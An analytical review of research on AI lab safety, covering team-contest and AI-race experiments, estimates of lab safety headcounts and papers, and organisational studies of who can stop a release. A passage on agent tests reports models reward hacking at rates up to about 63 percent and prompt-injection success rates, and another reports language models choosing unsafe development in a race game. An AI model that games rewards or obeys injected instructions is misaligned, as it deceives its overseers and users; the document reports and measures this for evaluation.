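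Harrison and Hirshleifer found much more waste in a best-shot game without rival teams, where players spent about four times the predicted amount. Sheremeta attributes the difference to Harrison and Hirshleifer's players all being alike. When one member is visibly keener than the rest, everyone can guess who should do the work. His explanation supports naming one person in advance to attempt a hard research problem, but the two experiments also differed in other ways.

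Under weakest link, students coordinated less well than Sheremeta concludes. Sheremeta says they reached the best equilibrium because their average effort was close to 7.5, but the lowest effort on each team averaged only 4.8. The three members of a team spent 21.6 francs in total on average. They would have got the same result for 14.4 francs if each had spent 4.8, so a third of the spending was wasted. The most common choice was around 5, and some students spent much more.

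A lab could make the same mistake if it judged its safety by how careful its staff are on average. In these teams, the average effort was 7.2, one and a half times the effort that counted. The gap between members narrowed with practice, even though the teams changed every round. People who work together for years might do better.

### One enthusiast against a better-motivated team

In the unequal contests, a team with one enthusiast (90/15/15) faced a team with better-motivated workers (60/30/30).

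| Rule | Average efforts of the 90/15/15 team | Average efforts of the 60/30/30 team | Predicted wins for the 60/30/30 team | Actual wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total effort | 25.0, 7.2, 7.2 | 19.1, 12.0, 12.0 | 40% | 59% |
| Best shot | 32.9, 4.1, 4.1 | 19.4, 5.9, 5.9 | 40% | 44% |
| Weakest link | 7.5, 5.6, 5.6 | 7.2, 6.8, 6.8 | 67% | 58% |

The prediction failed under total effort, where the team with better-motivated workers won 59 percent of the contests instead of the predicted 40. Its strong member was expected to spend less against an opponent who valued the prize at 90, but spent slightly more than in the equal contests. Its weak members also contributed far more than that opponent's weak teammates did.

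The 59 percent win rate is probably inflated. The two teams spent 43.1 and 39.5 francs on average, which would give the better-motivated team about a 52 percent chance of winning. The computer drew each winner by lottery, and in roughly 180 contests, luck can easily shift the share of wins by several percentage points. It is safer to conclude that the enthusiast's advantage disappeared than that the other team was much stronger.

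The theory predicts a nearly even contest when effort gets steadily harder, because everyone's motivation then counts and each team's values add up to 120. The students behaved more as if their francs got harder to spend, although they did not.

Under the weakest-link rule, the enthusiast spent more than the teammates, which Sheremeta suggests may have been to encourage them to do the same. Only the lowest spending on the team counted, and it averaged 4.0, so nearly half of the enthusiast's spending had no effect on the result. A passionate head of safety may have the same problem if the lab's weakest point is a task that nobody else cares about.

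### Coordination without a prize

Sheremeta's weakest-link teams did well compared with those in earlier experiments. Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil studied such games without a rival team in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure* (1990). According to Sheremeta, they and others found that people commonly fail to reach the best equilibrium. To reach it, each player has to trust that nobody else will do less.

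Later experimenters tried to solve this problem by letting players talk beforehand, keeping the same players together, and gradually adding people to a small group. The last method may be relevant to a lab that is hiring quickly. Sheremeta proposes competition between teams as another solution, but his experiment can't show that it works because all his teams had rivals. Bornstein, Gneezy and Nagel provided better evidence in 2002, when they found that competition improved coordination compared with a version of the game based on Van Huyck and colleagues' design.

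Even if competition helps, the benefit may not extend to safety work. A carelessly configured test environment may not set an AI lab back in its race, so its safety staff are more like Van Huyck's players, who had no rival to beat. Sheremeta's weakest-link result is therefore probably too optimistic for safety staff.

### What later experiments confirmed

*Behavior in Group Contests* (Sheremeta, 2015) reviews the experiments on competing teams up to that year. Almost all found that people spend more than theory predicts, in some cases five times as much. Competition alone doesn't explain this, since teams tend to overspend by more than individuals competing without teammates, whose median overspending was 72 percent across 30 experiments. People also often contribute more than predicted to public goods when there is no rival, which is more relevant to safety work.

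The review also covers a field experiment in which people did actual work, picking oranges in a grove. Ido Erev and colleagues paid some pickers for their own oranges and others an equal share of their group's earnings. A third set of pickers competed in groups for a bonus and picked 35 percent more. Their output tended to rise over time, while the others' output tended to fall. But groups won the bonus by picking more oranges, so the result may not carry over to safety testing.

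The theory failed most clearly on team size. In one experiment, teams of three competed against teams of five for a prize that the winners shared equally. The theory predicted total efforts of about 23 for the smaller team and 14 for the larger one, so the smaller team should have won more often, but the larger team did. In every experiment on this question in the review, larger teams won more often, even when each member did less. Hiring thus seems more useful than it is in Baik's and Varian's models, at least where a team's effort is the sum of its members' efforts. Most of these teams had no more than five members, so the finding may not hold for a department of a hundred.

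Other researchers replicated the weakest-link results and found that most teams cooperated very well once their members could talk to each other. But better cooperation made the contest more intense, and the players ended up with less money. Communication between rival teams could instead reduce or even end the conflict. Similarly, better coordination among a lab's engineers may speed up a race between labs, while talks between labs may slow it. The best-shot result had much less support because, as of 2015, only Sheremeta's experiment had tested that rule in contests between teams.

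Unlike most of the theory, Gerald Eisenkopf's 2014 experiment gave each team a leader. Some leaders profited from high effort by their team, some profited from low effort, and some got a fixed payment. Members generally followed the leader's recommendation, and did so most when the leader's pay was fixed. This suggests that staff would be more likely to follow a chief executive's call for caution if the executive had no stake in the outcome. It also means that a leader who gains from speed can still get a team to follow willingly.

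In several experiments, people cooperated more within their team when they learned how their team ranked against others, even with no prize at stake. A public ranking of labs by safety might encourage similar cooperation on safety within each lab, though labs could respond by improving only what the ranking measures.

### Racing against one rival

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, a July 2026 paper by Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han, describes an experiment in which participants could gain by being unsafe, which was impossible in the team contests. Each participant played an entire company, so there were no teams.

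The researchers recruited participants online and had them play in pairs. In each round, both players chose between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. Unsafe development also earned more points each round, 2 or 2.4 depending on the rival's choice, compared with 0.6 or 1 for safe development. The race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20 percent chance of ending after the fifth and each later round. The player who was ahead when it ended won 100 points, worth £2.

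Only the winner risked a setback, or both players if they tied. A setback wiped out everything the player had earned in the race. The risk was the share of rounds in which the player had been unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the version of the game. For example, a winner who was unsafe in half the rounds had a 30 percent risk if the maximum was 60 percent. The loser kept the points from each round.

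With these payoffs, two players who are always safe can expect 59 points each. If both are always unsafe, each can expect 61 points when the maximum risk is 10 percent, 27 when it is 60 percent and 7 when it is 90 percent. But a player who stays safe while the rival is always unsafe can expect only about 5. A player facing such a rival therefore does better by being unsafe too, even at the two higher risk levels, where both would score more if both were safe.

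Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered their main hypotheses, recording them before they collected the data. They expected participants to act safely more often when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent. They also expected people's general attitude to risk, measured by a choice between gambles, to predict how they would race. The results supported neither hypothesis. Participants were unsafe in about 56 percent of rounds at both levels of risk, and their choice of gamble did not predict how they raced.

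After seeing these results, the researchers added the 10 percent version, in which participants were unsafe 64 percent of the time. The difference is statistically significant in a simple comparison but not in the main analysis, which adjusts for the participants' backgrounds and the course of the race. The samples also differed, with South Africans making up 69 percent of participants in the 10 percent version and 23 percent in the 60 percent version. People may well be more reckless when the danger is very low, but this is weak evidence for it.

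The failed hypotheses are a problem for race models in which labs respond precisely to danger. Fernández Domingos and Han built their own model, in which higher-earning strategies spread through a population. In its standard form, almost everyone acts unsafely when the maximum risk is 60 percent, and almost nobody does when it is 90 percent. To match how the real participants behaved, they had to make earnings matter much less to which strategies spread and allow for much more random behaviour.

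In their game, coming second can protect a player from disaster, but it wouldn't protect a real lab from a global catastrophe. When the maximum risk is 90 percent and the rival is always unsafe, a player does best by being safe once and unsafe from then on. The player stays half a step behind and loses the race, but keeps about 17 points, compared with an expected 7 for matching the rival from the start.

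### Copying a rival or falling behind

Since the planned comparisons had found little, the researchers looked for other patterns in the data. The main analysis covers 2,888 choices by 338 participants. The strongest predictor of an unsafe choice was whether the rival had been unsafe in the previous round. If a player had been safe in that round, an unsafe move by the rival nearly doubled the odds that the player would be unsafe next, which would raise a 50 percent chance to about 65 percent.

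The evidence that falling behind makes people unsafe is much weaker, although the paper's title presents it as the main finding. The researchers ran two full versions of their analysis. In the one that accounts for each player's first move, being further ahead goes with less unsafe development, but the result is only just significant (*p* = 0.048). In the other, it isn't significant (*p* = 0.11).

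Even the significant result applies only after rounds in which both players were safe. Among players who had just been unsafe, the same estimates show the opposite pattern, with leaders slightly more likely to be unsafe again. Simpler versions of the analysis also show a slight tendency in that direction. The data better support a title about copying an unsafe rival.

But the evidence for copying isn't conclusive either. In the preregistered analysis, a player's own last move was the strongest predictor, and people who had just been unsafe were less likely to be unsafe again. The effect of the rival's last move was less than half as large as in the main analysis and narrowly missed significance (*p* = 0.057). The preregistered analysis accounts for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout, so part of the apparent copying in the main analysis may reflect such differences. But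 a pair may also have become reckless because its members copied each other.

The researchers caution that these patterns don't establish cause and effect. The experiment also doesn't test whether competition makes people less safe, because every participant had a rival. If copying is real, one reckless AI lab could make the others less careful even if they aren't behind, and visible caution could spread the same way.

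### Language models in the same race

AI agents now do much of the work inside labs, so their choices in such a race are also of interest. In *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, including Fernández Domingos and Han, had seven language models play the same game and compared them with the human participants.

| Player | Unsafe choices in the first five rounds |
|---|---|
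| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| Humans | 56% |
| Three Gemini Flash models | 73–83% |

GPT-5.4-nano's average is almost the same as the human one, but players with similar averages can behave very differently. Most of the models repeated a few patterns of play, while the human participants showed every pattern that Pham and colleagues identified. Claude Opus 5 was unsafe in nearly every round when the maximum risk was 10 percent and almost never when it was 90 percent. The preregistered hypothesis was that people would respond to danger in this way.

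Instructions had a much larger effect than people's own attitudes to risk. In the five models Pham and colleagues tested for this, changing the description of a company's executive from very cautious to very risk-seeking raised the share of unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points. If a lab delegated decisions about its pace to AI agents, the wording of their instructions could therefore greatly affect how often they made unsafe choices.

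Pham and colleagues also ran races among three to five copies of the same model. GPT-5-nano was unsafe 16 percent of the time with three players, 27 percent with four and 22 percent with five. GPT-5.4-nano was unsafe 84 to 87 percent of the time. Race models differ on whether having more labs is more dangerous, and these results can't settle the question because the payoffs changed with the number of players and each version had only ten races.

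It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested this in detail only for an eighth model, the small Qwen2.5-7B. It recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time but updated the state of the race correctly only 22 percent. Stronger models may do much better, but the paper doesn't establish that the seven it compares were reasoning about the race, so they are a poor substitute for experiments with people.

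### Putting a team inside each lab

None of these experiments combines a team inside each lab with a choice between speed and safety. Sheremeta's players competed in teams but did not face that choice, and the people and models in the AI races faced it without teammates. The experiments therefore can't measure how much competition reduces the effect of a safety team's work.

An experiment that did combine the two could use two labs, each with a leader and three safety staff. In each round, the staff would receive ten tokens each and decide how many to spend on safety work and how many to keep as pay. A computer would combine their efforts under one of the aggregation rules. The better the combined result, the less speed the lab would lose for each unit of safety. The leader would see this tradeoff and then decide how safe to be. The lab that was ahead at the end would win a prize, but its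 choices could also cause a disaster that wiped out all earnings in both labs.

The experiment would first compare aggregation rules, with labs assigned to them at random. If safety staff behave like Sheremeta's students, members who care less will still contribute under the total-effort rule. Under the weakest-link rule, safety staff might do worse than his students did, because safety work wouldn't win them the prize.

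Some labs should race against a computer, and others should have no rival. The experimenters could choose the computer's moves and head start at random. If leaders became less safe after the computer made a random unsafe move, they would have to be responding to the rival, and the change couldn't be explained by some pairs being more reckless than others. Random head starts would similarly test whether falling behind makes leaders less safe. The labs without a rival would show how much safety people choose without competition.

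To measure the offset, the experimenters could give labs a tool that speeds up safety work regardless of staff effort. Suppose the tool would cut the risk of disaster from 40 to 28 percent if nobody changed their behaviour. The staff might then work less, raising the risk to 30 percent, and the leader might go faster, raising it to 33. The lab would have lost 2 points of the 12-point gain to free riding and 3 to the race. Recording the staff's efforts separately from the leader's choice would let the experimenters measure each loss.

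Pay is also worth varying, with the staff and leader sharing the prize in some labs and receiving a fixed wage in others. If those with a share of the prize chose less safety, it would support the prediction that people with a stake in winning give up more by being cautious. Eisenkopf's result also suggests that staff may trust a leader's call for caution more when the leader has a fixed wage.

Testing everything at once would take a great many participants. A first experiment could compare total effort with weakest link, each with and without a computer rival. With 40 labs in each of the four versions, it would need 640 people, while Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 471. Every lab should race both with and without the tool, in random order, because ordinary differences between labs could easily hide an effect of 3 points.

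The size of the offset would still depend on the prizes and risks the experimenters chose. The direction of people's responses would be more informative, especially if it stayed the same when the stakes changed. Some sessions should also use people who work at AI labs, since students and online volunteers have never had to decide whether to delay a release.

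## Counts of safety staff, research and hiring

The leading labs don't publish how many people work on safety, so outsiders have to estimate. In March 2026 Parmy Olson, a technology columnist at Bloomberg Opinion, asked several labs for figures. They declined, so she got an estimate from Glass.ai, a London firm that gathers business data from public sources. Olson (2026) argues in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't* that the estimate shows a "disturbing imbalance" between spending on safety roles and spending on more powerful models.

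### Who counts as safety staff

The full column, reprinted in Mint as *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*, gives a combined count of 373 full-time safety staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. The four labs employ an estimated 11,000 people or more, so about 3.4 percent of their employees work full-time on safety.

Glass.ai searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles for people who align AI with human values, keep it secure or protect users' mental health. The search included fellows on temporary contracts and people who report bugs for a reward, who are not really full-time staff. It missed anyone whose public profile doesn't indicate safety work. The first error raises the count and the second lowers it, and nobody outside the labs can tell which is larger.

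OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all told Olson that the estimate was too low, but none offered a better one. Anthropic objected that all its key teams do some safety work, so the figure of 119 for its own staff leaves out many people. This is fair in principle, because 500 engineers who each spent one day a week on safety would do as much safety work as 100 full-time staff, and a count of the safety team would miss all of it. But without figures from Anthropic, no one can check how much such work adds.

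The survey for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades nine labs, asked how many full-time technical staff work on safety research teams. Five labs answered the survey, but only the Chinese lab Z.ai gave a number, "10+", for a team that works on the immediate safety of its products.

A narrower definition gives much smaller figures. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* counts only teams that work full time on technical safety research, and estimates 40 people at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind, 15 at OpenAI and 5 at Meta. It puts the whole field at about 600 people, so the four labs would employ about 15 percent of it. When a reader was surprised by the low figures for Anthropic and Google DeepMind, the author conceded that they might be too low, because both companies were growing fast and many staff work on safety part of the time. The author calls each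 figure an "intuitive guess" based on team pages, LinkedIn and published work.

The two estimates of Anthropic's safety staff are 40 and 119, depending partly on which staff are included. They are about half a year apart, so growth explains some of the gap. But even if the research teams had grown by half in that time, to 60, adding security staff and people who protect users would still have roughly doubled the figure. Adding everyone who enforces the lab's rules on misuse could raise it further. These definitions are all reasonable, but they suit different concerns. The 40 is probably more useful to someone worried about models that deceive their developers, while someone worried about stolen models needs a count that includes security staff.

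The narrow figure for OpenAI has some support. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former researcher there, told Fortune (2024) that the number of staff working on AGI safety had dropped from about 30 to 16 that year. However, OpenAI listed eight areas of technical safety research, from interpreting models to controlling them, in its answer to the Future of Life Institute's survey. Fifteen people would be about two per area, so the figure looks too low for 2026.

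### What the labs publish

Publications are easier to count than people. For *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, Finke (2026) collected 59 blog posts from OpenAI, 86 from Anthropic and 233 papers from Google DeepMind. Finke used a language model, Gemini Flash 3, to estimate from each title the probability that the work was about safety, capabilities or something else. Finke then rounded each safety probability to 0 or 1, so a title at 55 percent counted fully as safety research and one at 45 percent didn't count, and fitted a trend to each lab's share of safety research.

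The share of safety research rose at OpenAI, rose slightly at Google DeepMind and fell clearly at Anthropic. Finke calls the fall the biggest surprise in the data and takes it as a sign that Anthropic's reputation for safety dates mostly from 2023. He also suggests that Anthropic's product teams may simply have become more vocal. A reader of his study suggested that the fall could instead reflect where Anthropic publishes, since it posts much of its safety work on a separate alignment blog that Finke's program apparently didn't search. Finke agreed that a second version should include the blog. Under either of these alternative explanations, the measured share could fall without anyone at Anthropic doing less safety research.

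The Future of Life Institute's list of safety papers gives further reason for doubt. The list covers work that could plausibly help prevent large-scale harm, and builds on a collection by Zach Stein-Perlman of the watchdog site AI Lab Watch. It includes 7 Anthropic papers from 2023, 11 from 2024 and 20 from 2025. But a lab's count can rise while safety papers fall as a share of its publications. For example, if a lab goes from 10 safety papers among 20 publications to 20 among 80, the count doubles but the share drops from 50% to 25%.

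OpenAI and Google DeepMind show the opposite pattern. Between 2024 and 2025, OpenAI's safety papers fell from 12 to 9 and Google DeepMind's from 11 to 9, although Finke finds a rising share at both. Drops of two or three papers could easily be due to chance. Still, someone could praise either lab by citing the share or criticise it by citing the count.

Finke's shares are also a poor guide to how labs divide their research effort, because labs rarely publish work that would help a rival build better models. Suppose a lab produces 20 safety papers and 200 capability papers, and publishes all of the safety papers but only 20 of the others. Half of its publications are then about safety, compared with 9 percent of its research. Google DeepMind also publishes a lot of science that has nothing to do with language models, which lowers its safety share. Finke warns against directly comparing Google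 DeepMind's index of papers with the other labs' blogs.

### Hiring and compute

In *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, written for the research organisation Epoch AI, Denain and Hutcheson (2026) analysed the labs' open positions in early March 2026. Research made up 12 percent of open roles at Anthropic and 7 percent at OpenAI. Sales and related work made up 31 percent at Anthropic, up from 17 percent a year earlier, and 28 percent at OpenAI, up from 18 percent.

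Denain and Hutcheson give no separate figure for safety openings, but OpenAI can't have had many. Its 21 openings in chip development were 3 percent of its total, which implies around 700 open roles, about 50 of them in research. Safety research would be some part of those 50. Denain and Hutcheson caution that a single advertisement may lead to ten hires or to none, and that openings show little about the staff a lab already has.

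The boom in sales jobs also makes percentages like Glass.ai's hard to interpret. If a lab with 100 safety staff among 2,000 employees hires 1,000 salespeople, the safety share falls from 5 to 3.3 percent, but the safety team is the same size and the models are no more dangerous. The number of safety researchers per capability researcher would be a better measure, since capability researchers create much of the safety staff's work.

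None of the labs appears to disclose what share of its compute goes to safety. This may be the most serious gap in the data, because researchers can't run large experiments without compute. The 20 percent that OpenAI announced in 2023 was a pledge about future use, and the 5 percent in Gan's model is an illustration. Finke reports that safety researchers he knows at Google DeepMind find it harder to get resources or permission to publish. This is hearsay from a few acquaintances, but a headcount would not show such problems.

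Labs are more open about what they give to outsiders. OpenAI, for example, committed $7.5 million in February 2026 to The Alignment Project, a fund for independent research created by the UK AI Security Institute. Such grants support safety research, but they aren't evidence of how a lab treats its own safety team.

### Do the counts match the grades?

Seven experts graded the labs on 37 indicators for the Future of Life Institute's index, using evidence up to June 2026. An average of 4.0 is an A and 0 is an F. The table compares the scores with the 2025 staff estimates and the institute's count of safety papers.

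| Lab | Technical safety researchers | Safety papers, 2023 to May 2026 | Score and grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 40 | 46 | 2.66 (C+) |
| OpenAI | 15 | 28 | 2.28 (C) |
| Google DeepMind | 30 | 40 | 2.01 (C) |
| Meta | 5 | 9 | 1.32 (D+) |
| Z.ai | 10+ (its own figure) | 0 | 0.88 (D-) |
| Alibaba Cloud | no estimate | 4 | 0.87 (D-) |
| xAI | no estimate | 0 | 0.65 (F) |
| DeepSeek | no estimate | 0 | 0.47 (F) |
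| Mistral | no estimate | 0 | 0.33 (F) |

Labs with more safety papers have much better scores, with a correlation of 0.95 (1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship). But the experts saw the paper counts when they chose their grades, so some of the correlation comes from the grading itself. Rich and well-established labs also tend to have more researchers, papers, outside testers and published policies, and the correlation can't separate the effects of these. The correlation mostly reflects the gap between three leading labs and the rest. Among those three, Google DeepMind has 12 more papers than OpenAI but a lower score.

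The staff estimates are even weaker evidence. The four labs in the 2025 estimate rank in nearly the same order by staff as by score, with only OpenAI and Google DeepMind swapped. But if staff numbers were unrelated to scores, two rankings of four labs would still agree at least this well one time in six. The staff estimates and paper counts also don't confirm each other, because the staff estimates relied partly on what each organisation had published.

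The grades largely measure what labs say and do about safety, rather than how much harm they avoid. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that Meta rose from sixth place to fourth in the latest index, while xAI fell from fourth to seventh. The institute credits Meta with a more detailed safety framework and with rewards for people who find flaws linked to catastrophic risks. Both may be valuable, but a lab can publish a better framework without making its models safer. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) points out that the scores do not certify how safely a model behaves in use.

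### Tests closer to outcomes

Tests of the models themselves come closer to measuring outcomes. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* describes a tracker, run by the AI safety startup Gray Swan, of how models behave as agents. One test measures reward hacking, in which a model exploits a loophole to score well without doing the task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did this in 0.8 percent of cases, two of Anthropic's models in 4.1 percent, xAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9 percent and Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 percent.

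Google DeepMind did best on prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in text that the model reads. Attackers succeeded against its Gemini 4 Argon only 2.3 percent of the time within 15 attempts. The lab therefore ranks first on this test and far down on the other, perhaps partly because the two results come from different models. Even so, one headcount for the whole lab can't predict both results, and what its safety staff worked on may matter more than how many there are.

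Finke thinks it is rational for a lab to do more safety research as its models become more powerful. More powerful models can also do more damage, so a lab that hires in response may have more safety staff and more incidents than before, even if each new person prevents some harm. A comparison across labs would then make safety staff look useless or even harmful. To estimate their effect, a researcher would need to compare labs with equally capable models, or find a lab where the number of safety staff changed for reasons unrelated to danger. Such cases will be rare because there are so few leading labs.

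### When a headcount is informative

The aggregation rule also affects how informative a headcount is. We can compare teams of 40 and 119 people, the two figures for Anthropic, by assuming each person's effort is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1.

| Rule | Expected result with 40 people | Expected result with 119 people |
|---|---|---|
| Total effort | 20 | 59.5 |
| Best shot | 0.976 | 0.992 |
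| Weakest link | 0.024 | 0.008 |

Under total effort, tripling the team triples the result, so headcount is a good guide. Free riding makes headcount less reliable, although the experiments suggest that real teams do gain from new members. Under best shot, the larger team does barely better, because a team of 40 almost certainly includes someone excellent already. Under weakest link, the larger team does worse, because it is more likely to include someone careless.

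Best shot also suggests another way to read one of Olson's examples. A single good author may write a better document than a committee of thirty, so it isn't necessarily a sign of misplaced priorities, as Olson presents it, that one person was the main author of the constitution, the long document that sets out how Anthropic's Claude models should behave. Olson herself notes that about a dozen of Google DeepMind's roughly 4,000 people did most of the work on protein folding that won a Nobel Prize.

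Real safety teams divide up their work, so 119 people would rarely all work on the same weakest-link task. The headcount is still a poor guide, because it doesn't show whether anyone is covering the most neglected task. A lab could hire 50 more interpretability researchers and still have nobody checking the network settings of its test environments. The person who configures those environments may also be an ordinary engineer, whom neither Glass.ai nor the 2025 estimate would count. For weakest-link work, a count of the people assigned to each critical task would be far more useful than a total, and labs could publish one without revealing much to their rivals.

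## Studies and company documents on who can act on safety concerns

A lab can put a capable person on every critical task and still release a model that one of them considers unsafe. That person may have found the problem too late, may lack the information to prove it, or may have no authority to delay the release. Suppose, for illustration, that a safety team finds 80 percent of the serious flaws in its lab's models before release, that 70 percent of these findings reach the lab's leaders, and that the leaders act on half of the findings they receive. The team's work then stops 28 percent of serious flaws (0.8 × 0.7 × 0.5). If the team found every flaw, this would rise only to 35 percent. If leaders instead acted on 80 percent of the findings they received, it would rise to about 45 percent with the same staff.

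Nobody has published such figures for a lab. Interviews with staff can show where findings get lost, though not how often.

### Ethics staff who had to persuade

The most detailed interviews are with a related group, the ethics staff who look for unfairness and other social harms in technology companies' AI products. For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Ali, Christin and colleagues contacted more than 150 people and interviewed 25. Most of those interviewed were current or former ethics staff, and four worked in machine learning without a focus on ethics. The companies had between about 6,000 and hundreds of thousands of employees.

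Product teams were mostly friendly to the ethics staff, but the staff could rarely insist on a change before launch. They had to persuade product managers, who controlled the time and the money. Product teams often consulted the ethics staff only after training a model, when any serious change would delay the launch. A former engineer said that sometimes no vice-president would back the ethics staff if they got in the way of a product.

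Companies also rewarded people for improving numbers such as revenue and monthly users, which ethics work seldom did. One intern had to look for proof that his company would lose more money by leaving a product alone than by slowing its use, and he never saw evidence that strong. He also had three bosses in three months because the company kept reorganising, which breaks up the personal relationships that persuasion depends on. Another interviewee left his company because he expected to be the one telling teams to cancel a launch, with nothing to protect him if he did.

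Some managers may never have heard the concerns. A director who oversaw automated products told Ali and colleagues that he had never needed the fairness team and that ethical problems rarely surfaced. Yet academics had repeatedly criticised his part of the company for racial bias in its algorithms.

In *Where Responsible AI meets Reality*, Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2020) found much the same in interviews with 26 people from 19 organisations, most of them in the United States. Fourteen worked alone on responsible AI, and 11 did it as volunteers on top of their official jobs. Their organisations mostly acted only under outside pressure, for example from journalists or regulators. Some staff therefore asked in meetings what would happen if ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, found out. Several thought colleagues listened to them because of their seniority, an advantage that a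 junior tester with a worrying result would lack.

Both studies recruited some interviewees through other interviewees, and many people turned Ali and colleagues down because of confidentiality agreements or legal advice. The most secretive companies may therefore be missing, while people with a grievance may have been keener to talk. Neither study tracked a set of concerns to see how many led to a product change. Ali and colleagues cite a survey in which 80 percent of algorithm auditors had seen at least some of their recommendations go unimplemented, but that figure doesn't measure what share of recommendations clients ignored, because it includes auditors who had only one ignored.

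Rakova and colleagues also held a workshop at a machine learning conference, where several groups wanted people at many levels, from individual employees to board members, to be able to veto AI systems without being overruled. This would probably go too far in a large lab. If 200 employees each had a 1 percent chance of wrongly judging a safe model dangerous, and their mistakes were independent, together they would block 87 percent of safe releases. A right to hold a release for two days while others check the concern would disrupt releases much less and still help the tester whose warning comes late.

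### From ethics teams to frontier safety teams

No published study seems to examine frontier safety teams the way Ali and colleagues examined ethics staff. The closest recent work is *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), based on interviews from August and September 2025. The interviewees included seven research scientists at frontier AI companies and four who had left such companies. The interviewers asked about deployment decisions, but they focused on AI that automates AI research, not on what happens to a safety finding inside a lab.

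Some of the older findings probably apply less to frontier labs. Of six product managers who answered a separate question from Ali and colleagues, only one had heard of an ethics team at their company. That seems very unlikely at a lab whose safety policy gets news coverage. The leading labs also have written policies that require testing models for dangerous abilities before release, so the staff who run those tests don't have to persuade product managers to accept them. A few of Ali and colleagues' interviewees worked at companies with mandatory reviews, and they usually liked the reviews.

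Safety teams are likely to find it harder than ethics teams to prove their concerns, because they may be warning of a catastrophe that has never happened. An ethics team can compare a model's error rates for different groups of people. Safety teams surely face launch pressure too, since labs in the race models have strong reasons to hurry. How far they share ethics teams' lack of authority depends on each lab's rules.

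### Can good organisation keep failures rare?

Other hazardous industries have had decades to work out who should be able to stop an operation. In the 1980s, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts, studied air traffic control, a nuclear power plant and the US Navy's aircraft carriers. They called these "high-reliability organisations" because they ran dangerous technology with very few serious accidents.

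On a carrier's flight deck, even the lowest-ranking sailor has the authority, and the duty, to stop flight operations if they see a danger. The psychologist Karl Weick, who worked with Roberts, retold the story of a seaman on the USS *Carl Vinson* who reported losing a tool on the deck. The ship sent its airborne planes to bases on land until the crew found the tool, and the next day the seaman's superiors commended him at a ceremony. The ethics worker who quit rather than be the one to stop a launch was in roughly the opposite position. Weick thought that reliable organisations pay close attention to small failures and, when trouble starts, let the person who knows most decide, whatever their rank.

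*Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), which applies this research to AI, cautions against treating safety culture as a component that managers can install to reduce risk by a predictable amount. Whether a warning changes anything still depends on the authority and incentives around the person who gives it.

The sociologist Charles Perrow was more pessimistic. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), written after the Three Mile Island nuclear accident, he argued that some systems will eventually fail however well people run them. Their parts interact in ways nobody can foresee, and they are tightly coupled, meaning that one event leads to the next too quickly for anyone to step in. Small faults eventually combine into a disaster, and an extra safety device adds another part that can interact with the rest. Unforeseen interactions require people on the spot who are free to improvise, but tight coupling requires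 strict central control, and Perrow doubted that an organisation could have both. The Berkeley group replied that aircraft carriers come close, because crews follow the hierarchy in routine work and defer to expertise when the pace picks up.

Scott Sagan, a political scientist, compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using the history of American nuclear weapons. He found so many near misses that he sided mostly with Perrow. La Porte objected that his group had never claimed good organisation could prevent every accident, and that the two theories were more compatible than Sagan suggested. The nuclear record doesn't settle the matter, because it contains many near misses but no accidental nuclear war. Perrow's theory is also hard to refute, since a system that hasn't failed yet may still fail. The Berkeley group chose organisations with good records, but less successful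 ones may have had the same habits.

Each theory seems right about a different danger at AI labs. Perrow classed research and development firms as complex but loosely coupled, which fits the decision to release a model. A finished model can sit unused for weeks, which leaves time for someone to object. An AI agent with access to many computers is much more tightly coupled, because it can do damage in minutes, before an employee with the authority to stop it has read the logs. Staff authority should therefore help more with releases than with runaway agents, for which labs need automatic barriers.

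Even for releases, the comparison with an aircraft carrier is too favorable to labs. A carrier's crew repeats similar operations thousands of times and can learn from each small mistake, while labs replace their main technology every few months. Labs may also lose customers to a rival when they delay a release, a risk a carrier doesn't face when it stops flights for an afternoon.

### How deviations come to seem normal

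An organisation can also lower its standards without anyone deciding to. The space shuttle *Challenger* broke up in January 1986, killing all seven people on board, after hot gas escaped through a joint in a booster rocket. Rubber rings should have sealed the joint. The sociologist Diane Vaughan traced the history of these seals in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996).

Engineers had found heat damage to a seal as early as the second shuttle flight, in 1981. The design didn't allow for any such damage, but they analysed it, concluded that there was still a margin of safety, and let the flights continue. When similar damage appeared again, it fell within what they had already accepted, and somewhat worse damage then seemed only a small step further. Vaughan called this the "normalization of deviance". On her account, the managers followed NASA's review procedures and got approval at each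 step, and they didn't knowingly break safety rules to meet a schedule.

On the night before the launch, engineers at the company that made the boosters advised against flying in such cold weather. NASA managers challenged their evidence, and the company's managers withdrew the advice after a private discussion. One of the engineers, Roger Boisjoly, later testified that he had been unable to quantify his concern. Like the intern who had to prove that an unsafe product would lose money, he had access to the decision-makers but bore the burden of proof because he wanted to slow down.

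This pattern is much easier to see after an accident than before one, because organisations that are learning also revise their rules. In its log of policy changes, Anthropic (2026) lists several ways it fell short of its safety policy in the first year. It finished one round of tests three days late, and some tests left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk, and the next version of the policy extended the interval between tests from three months to six.

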